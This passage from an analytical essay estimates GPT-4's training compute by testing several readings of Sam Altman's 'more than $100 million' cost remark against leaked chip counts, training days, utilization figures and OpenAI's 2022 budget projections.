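Amodei was describing the typical cost of large models, so applying his remark to a mid-sized model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given too high an estimate. Sonnet came out in 2024 from Amodei's company, and $100 million would have been a natural guess at its cost. That is nearly three times the midpoint of the range for what he later said it cost, and the compute estimate would have been too high by the same factor.

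The $1 billion figure converts to about 4.5e26 FLOP at the midpoint settings for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok-3, but nothing connects the remark to that model. With a few dozen large models to compare against, a close match to one of them is almost inevitable.

His essay on DeepSeek also contains dollar figures that are easy to misread. The models costing $1 million, $10 million and $100 million near the beginning are invented examples of how ability grows with spending. The $1 billion is his estimate of the purchase price of DeepSeek's 50,000 chips.

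Forecasts are even less suitable for conversion, partly because what is being priced tends to change from one figure to the next. In the 2024 interview, Amodei expected a single model to cost a few billion dollars in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. For 2027, he said companies wanted to build $100 billion clusters, which is a purchase price. ITPro's account of the podcast describes both the $10 billion and the $100 billion as training costs.

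The forecast for 2026 now looks too high for Anthropic itself. A $10 billion run would have taken more than half of the $18.8 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure for all purposes in the first nine months of the year.

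## GPT-4: what "more than $100 million" implies

Anthropic's remarks about Claude gave a rough cost, but Sam Altman's remark about GPT-4 gives only a minimum, and he didn't say what the money paid for. GPT-4 is still a useful case because you can compare each reading of his remark with the number of chips and days of training given in a detailed leak.

### What Altman said

Altman spoke in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, at an MIT event that The Decoder identifies as Imagination in Action. Rumors at the time put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million. When asked about this, Altman said it had cost more than that but didn't elaborate, according to Kundu in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

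As chief executive, Altman knows what OpenAI spent, so his answer is good evidence of a cost above $100 million. The rumor was about "training", but his answer is too short to show whether he meant the final run, the whole project, or the whole project including salaries.

Most later accounts kept the "more than" but changed other details. In *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, Meyer (2024) wrote that Altman had "vaguely pegged" the cost at that level, which makes a minimum sound like a loose estimate. Analytics Vidhya's *The End of the Giant AI Models Era* applied the figure to ChatGPT, which first ran on GPT-3.5, an earlier model.

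In Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), the interviewer, Ravi Belani, told Altman he had heard that GPT-3 cost $100 million and GPT-4 $400 million. (The GPT-3 figure is more than 20 times Lambda's estimate.) Belani invited corrections, but Altman offered none and agreed only that the cost would keep growing with each new model. His reply doesn't confirm the $400 million figure. Using that figure at $1.50 per A100-hour would give about 1.0e26 FLOP, four times what $100 million gives at the same price.

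Testimony on costs in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI seems to have been too general to settle what GPT-4 cost. Hürriyet Daily News' *Could anything but profit steer artificial intelligence* quotes a 2018 email in which Musk told OpenAI's founders that they needed "billions per year immediately", but gives no figure for GPT-4. Altman's answer at MIT appears to be the only direct statement about the model's cost by anyone who ran the company.

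### Converting $100 million

The chip used to train GPT-4 is easier to identify than the meaning of the remark. Cottier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that the H100 was released on September 21, 2022. GPT-4 must therefore have been trained on an earlier chip, which was the A100 according to the leak.

OpenAI took about seven months to test and write up GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Counting back the usual two months from the release date would have put the end of training too late, in January 2023, when H100s were beginning to arrive in large numbers.

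At 34 percent utilization, the middle of the leaked range, one A100-hour yields 3.8e17 FLOP. The table converts exactly $100 million under six readings, using the development multiplier of 2.2 and the 39 percent staff share from earlier.

| What the $100 million paid for | Price per A100-hour | Chip-hours in the final run | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, at an owner's cost | $0.69 | 145 million | 5.5e25 |
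| Final run, at a very low rent | $1.00 | 100 million | 3.8e25 |
| Final run, at a typical rent | $1.50 | 67 million | 2.5e25 |
| All development compute | $1.00 | 45 million | 1.7e25 |
| All development compute, and staff | $1.00 | 28 million | 1.1e25 |
| Purchase of the cluster | none | 7.4 million | 2.8e24 |

The last row assumes $30,700 per installed chip, which buys about 3,300 A100s, and a run of 95 days.

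Altman said "more than", so each result is a minimum under its assumptions. For example, if $100 million covered development compute at $1 per chip-hour, GPT-4's final run took at least 1.7e25 FLOP.

The first five readings differ by a factor of five, and most of their inputs are uncertain. The minimum for development compute falls to 9.5e24 with a multiplier of 4 instead of 2.2, and rises to 3.2e25 with a multiplier of 1.2. The 39 percent staff share is also probably too high for a company that rents its chips, as OpenAI did.

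#### What happens if you assume H100s

Altman spoke while cloud companies were installing H100s, so an analyst might well have reached for that chip. At $2 per chip-hour and the same utilization:

> $100 million ÷ $2 = 50 million chip-hours
>
> 50 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.34 ≈ 6.1e25 FLOP

That is 2.4 times the result for A100s at $1.50, because a dollar bought more computing on the newer chip.

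### The leaked account of the run

On July 10, 2023, SemiAnalysis published Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), a report on how OpenAI had built GPT-4. Patel and Wong say their information came from "many sources". The report was for paying subscribers, but its details soon appeared on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

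The fullest version of the training figures is in *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leaked summary:

- 25,000 A100s, approximately, ran for 90 to 100 days.
- Utilization was about 32 to 36 percent.
- Training compute was about 2.15e25 FLOP.
- At about $1 per A100-hour, the run would have cost about $63 million.

The summary attributes the low utilization partly to an "absurd number of failures" that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. The 34 percent therefore seems to reflect at least some of the lost time already, so subtracting that time again would count it twice.

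The $63 million is the leak's estimate, calculated by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed price, not a billed amount. Some retellings misreport this calculation. KDnuggets' *GPT-4 Details Have Been Leaked!* (2023) correctly presents $1 as a hypothetical price, but gives the $63 million as the cost of a single hour.

#### Do the figures agree with each other?

They nearly do. Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 to 60 million chip-hours. At the midpoint of 57 million and 34 percent utilization:

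> 57 million × 3,600 × 312 trillion × 0.34 ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

The cost is slightly off. At exactly $1 per chip-hour, $63 million buys 63 million chip-hours, or 105 days on 25,000 chips. The price is given only as "about" $1, which could explain the difference.

You can also count the operations. The leak describes GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, trained on 13 trillion tokens. It has 16 "experts" of about 111 billion parameters each, and each token passes through two of them. About 55 billion more parameters handle attention, so some 277 billion are active at a time:

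> 6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.16e25 FLOP

This matches the leaked total to within 1 percent. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters by mistake would give 1.4e26, more than six times as much.

The match more likely reflects how the leaked figures were calculated than confirms them. Someone could have calculated 2.15e25 FLOP from parameters and tokens, then divided by the chips' peak output over 90 to 100 days, which gives a utilization of 32 to 35 percent, almost exactly the leaked range. If the utilization was calculated this way, the leak contains two sets of facts (the model's design and data, and the chips and days), and the FLOP and utilization follow from them. That leaves only the plausibility of the utilization to check, and it is believable because it is close to the 29 to 35 percent implied for the open models with known compute.

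A later SemiAnalysis article, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), gives the same 2.15e25 FLOP and 90 to 100 days, but about 20,000 A100s instead of 25,000. That would require utilization of 40 to 44 percent. At 42 percent, $100 million spent on the final run at $1.50 per A100-hour would buy 3.1e25 FLOP instead of 2.5e25. The total stayed the same when the number of chips changed, which is another sign that it came from the model's design.

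The leaked figures leave out some training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI added a component for processing images and fine-tuned the model on roughly 2 trillion more tokens. If this fine-tuning used all the active parameters, it would add about 15 percent to the compute.

#### Who else vouches for it

OpenAI has not confirmed the leak. In June 2023, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, had told a similar story, describing GPT-4 as eight linked models of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the software library PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that such information gets passed around. Their agreement is only weak support, because both may have heard the story from the same person.

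Epoch AI's estimate doesn't provide a separate check either. Epoch AI says it estimated GPT-4's training time and hardware from secondhand reporting, and it uses the model as its example of a "speculative" entry, the category whose 90 percent interval extends by a factor of 31 above and below the estimate. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) still uses 90 to 100 days as the length of the original run.

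### One run, six price tags

Analysts' estimates of GPT-4's cost range from $40 million to $800 million, though they mostly agree about the training run. The table shows what each figure measures and how to approximate it from the leaked number of chips and days.

| Price tag | What it measures | Approximate reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus electricity | 57 million chip-hours × $0.69 = $39 million |
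| $63 million | Rent for the final run at an assumed low price | 63 million chip-hours × $1.00 = $63 million |
| $78 million | Rent for the final run at a listed price | 57 million chip-hours × $1.36 = $78 million |
| $90 million | Value the hardware lost during all of development | $40 million × 2.2 = $88 million |
| $500 million | Capital needed to create the model | 25,000 chips × $15,000 ÷ 0.7 = $536 million |
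| $800 million | Purchase price of the cluster | 25,000 chips × $30,700 = $768 million |

Cottier and colleagues estimated an ownership cost of $40 million for the final run. They consider such estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, so a true cost above $100 million wouldn't be very surprising even on this definition.

The $63 million and $78 million figures are both rental costs, and they differ mainly in the price per A100-hour. The $78 million appeared in the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which used cloud prices that Cottier and colleagues had collected, and it matches Azure's three-year price of $1.36. SemiAnalysis itself had used a higher price, $1.50, when Patel estimated the cost of other models in January 2023. At that price, GPT-4's run would have cost $86 million.

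Cottier and colleagues put the ownership cost of the hardware used to develop GPT-4 at $90 million, including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. The equivalent for GPT-3 was $4 million. They estimate that hardware makes up 47 to 64 percent of the total cost, so adding electricity and staff would bring GPT-4's total to about $140 million to $190 million.

The $500 million and $800 million figures differ because they allow different amounts for the equipment around the chips. Both start from $15,000 per A100, or $375 million for 25,000. The lower figure assumes that the chips make up 70 percent of the hardware cost. Cottier and colleagues' method adds more for servers and networking, which brings the total to roughly twice the price of the chips.

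If you treated all six figures as rent at $1.50 per chip-hour, the estimates would range from 1.0e25 to 2.0e26 FLOP. None of that variation would come from disagreement about how much computing GPT-4 took.

#### Does the capital count as a cost?

The $500 million figure differs from the others because it uses an unusual definition of cost. It counts the full price of the hardware, plus salaries, electricity and other running costs for up to about a year while the company designs and trains the model. By this definition, hardware made up about 80 percent of the cost, staff 18 percent and power 2 percent.

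One argument for counting this way is that the low rental prices used in other estimates are available only to customers who commit for several years. That commitment runs long past the end of training, and by the time it ends the chips have lost much of their value, so the contract is closer to buying the chips on credit than to renting them. A newcomer who wanted to build a model like GPT-4 would also need to find the whole sum, and a company risks that sum on the model making money.

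Subtracting the chips' resale value after training only partly solves the problem, because that value also depends on whether large models turn out to be profitable. If they don't, many owners will want to sell their chips at once and few people will want to buy them. If the models make a lot of money, old chips could be worth more than their owners paid.

The chips' full purchase price overstates the cost of the training run if they also did other work. Suppose a company pays $375 million for 25,000 A100s and uses them for 18 months: six for experiments, three for the final run and nine for serving customers. Developing the model takes half that time, so its share of the price is about $188 million, of which the final run accounts for $62.5 million. After the 18 months, the company can use the chips to train its next model or rent them out.

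That reply is too generous because it assumes the chips are never idle. Customer demand won't exactly match the available chips when training ends. A developer may also need to repeat part of the run, and if it has sold its chips, it may not be able to buy new ones when it needs them. So the cost to an owner is higher than simple depreciation, but probably well below the purchase price.

The capital cost is the right figure for judging who can afford to compete. It is the wrong one for estimating FLOP, because a purchase price doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

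The capital may also not have been OpenAI's, since Microsoft owned the data centers. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the Musk trial that the company could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so supplying OpenAI left less computing for Microsoft's own AI teams. When Altman was asked what GPT-4 had cost, he would more naturally have thought of what OpenAI paid than of what Microsoft spent on the data centers and their equipment.

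### OpenAI's spending in 2022

According to leaked financial projections, which are separate from both Altman's remark and the leak about GPT-4's training, OpenAI expected to spend $416.45 million on computing and data in 2022, $89.31 million on staff and $38.75 million on other operating expenses. GPT-4's final training run took place entirely within that year.

The $416 million is a ceiling on what OpenAI could have paid for the run. At 34 percent utilization, it would buy 1.6e26 FLOP at $1 per A100-hour, or 1.1e26 at $1.50. GPT-4 must have taken much less, since the same budget also covered data, research, other models and service to customers. The compute ceiling would be higher if Microsoft charged OpenAI far less than $1 per A100-hour, or if actual spending exceeded the $416 million, which is a projection.

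It is possible to go a little further by borrowing the share of R&D compute spending that Denain and Wu found for final runs, 10 to 23 percent. Applied to the whole $416 million, that gives a final run costing $42 million to $96 million:

> At $1.00: 1.6e25 to 3.7e25 FLOP
>
> At $1.50: 1.1e25 to 2.4e25 FLOP

The leaked 2.15e25 lies within both ranges. The shares come from later years and from companies that trained several models in the period. OpenAI in 2022 may have concentrated more of its budget on one model, which would make the estimate too low. The total also includes spending on data and on serving customers, which pushes the estimate up. There's no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

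The projection also suggests that staff made up 18 percent of OpenAI's combined spending on computing, data and staff. Using that share instead of 39 percent raises the lowest computing-based reading of Altman's remark from 1.1e25 to 1.4e25 FLOP.

### Which readings fit

To test a reading, work out what the leaked run would have cost on that definition, then ask whether the result is more than $100 million. With 57 million chip-hours:

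| Reading | Cost of the leaked run | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Final run at $0.69 | $39 million | No |
| Final run at $1.00 | $57 million | No |
| Final run at $1.50 | $86 million | Not quite |
| Development compute at $1.00 | $125 million | Yes |
| Development compute at $1.50 | $188 million | Yes |
| Development compute at $1.00, and staff | $206 million | Yes |
| Purchase of the cluster | $768 million | Yes |

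The reading that prices chips at an owner's cost, $0.69 per chip-hour, is the hardest to reconcile with the leak. At that rate, a final run that alone cost more than $100 million would have used at least 5.5e25 FLOP, over two and a half times the leaked total. OpenAI also rented its chips, so an owner's cost was probably the wrong price for its spending.

At $1.50, the final run costs slightly less than $100 million. A price of $1.80 would take it past that figure, and so would smaller changes to several inputs together. For example, including the extra training on images brings the cost at $1.50 to about $99 million. OpenAI's known price of $1.29 is evidence against a higher one, but it dates from 2024, and nobody has published what OpenAI paid in 2022. If SemiAnalysis' later count of 20,000 chips is right, the price would have to be about $2.20 to reach $100 million, which is harder to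 believe.

Development compute is probably the best reading of the figure, though not by a wide margin. It fits without adjustment at either price, with or without staff costs, and a chief executive could naturally mean it when saying what a model cost. The purchase price of the cluster also fits the figure, and the main argument against that reading is that OpenAI didn't buy the cluster.

We can't tell from the remark alone which of these readings is right. A minimum of $100 million is compatible with a true figure of $125 million or $768 million, and only the leak gives a reason to prefer some definitions over others. If the leak is wrong by a factor of two, so is the column of costs. At 4.3e25 FLOP, for instance, the final run would have cost $114 million even at $1 per chip-hour, and we wouldn't need to include experiments to get above $100 million.

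The published cost figures don't add support either. The figures of $40 million, $78 million, $90 million, $500 million and $800 million can all be approximately reproduced from 25,000 chips and 90 to 100 days, so their agreement with one another mostly shows that the analysts had similar information about the run.

The two dollar figures from inside OpenAI narrow the compute estimate even without the leak. Dividing and multiplying 2.15e25 FLOP by Epoch AI's factor of 31 gives an interval from 7e23 to 6.7e26 FLOP. At the low end, the final run would have cost less than $3 million at $1.50 per chip-hour, which is very hard to reconcile with Altman's remark. At the high end, it would have cost $1.7 billion even at $1 per chip-hour, about four times OpenAI's projected spending on computing and data for the year. If Altman's figure included development compute and staff, and OpenAI paid around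 $1 per chip-hour, the remark and the budget together imply a range of about 1e25 to 1.6e26 FLOP.

In April 2023, before the leak, an analyst who had only Altman's answer might have taken the geometric midpoint of the readings from 1.1e25 to 3.8e25 and reported 2.0e25. That is within 10 percent of the leaked total, but only by luck, because the method treats a minimum as an estimate. If Altman had been asked about $50 million instead, he could have given the same answer, and the method would have produced an estimate half as large.
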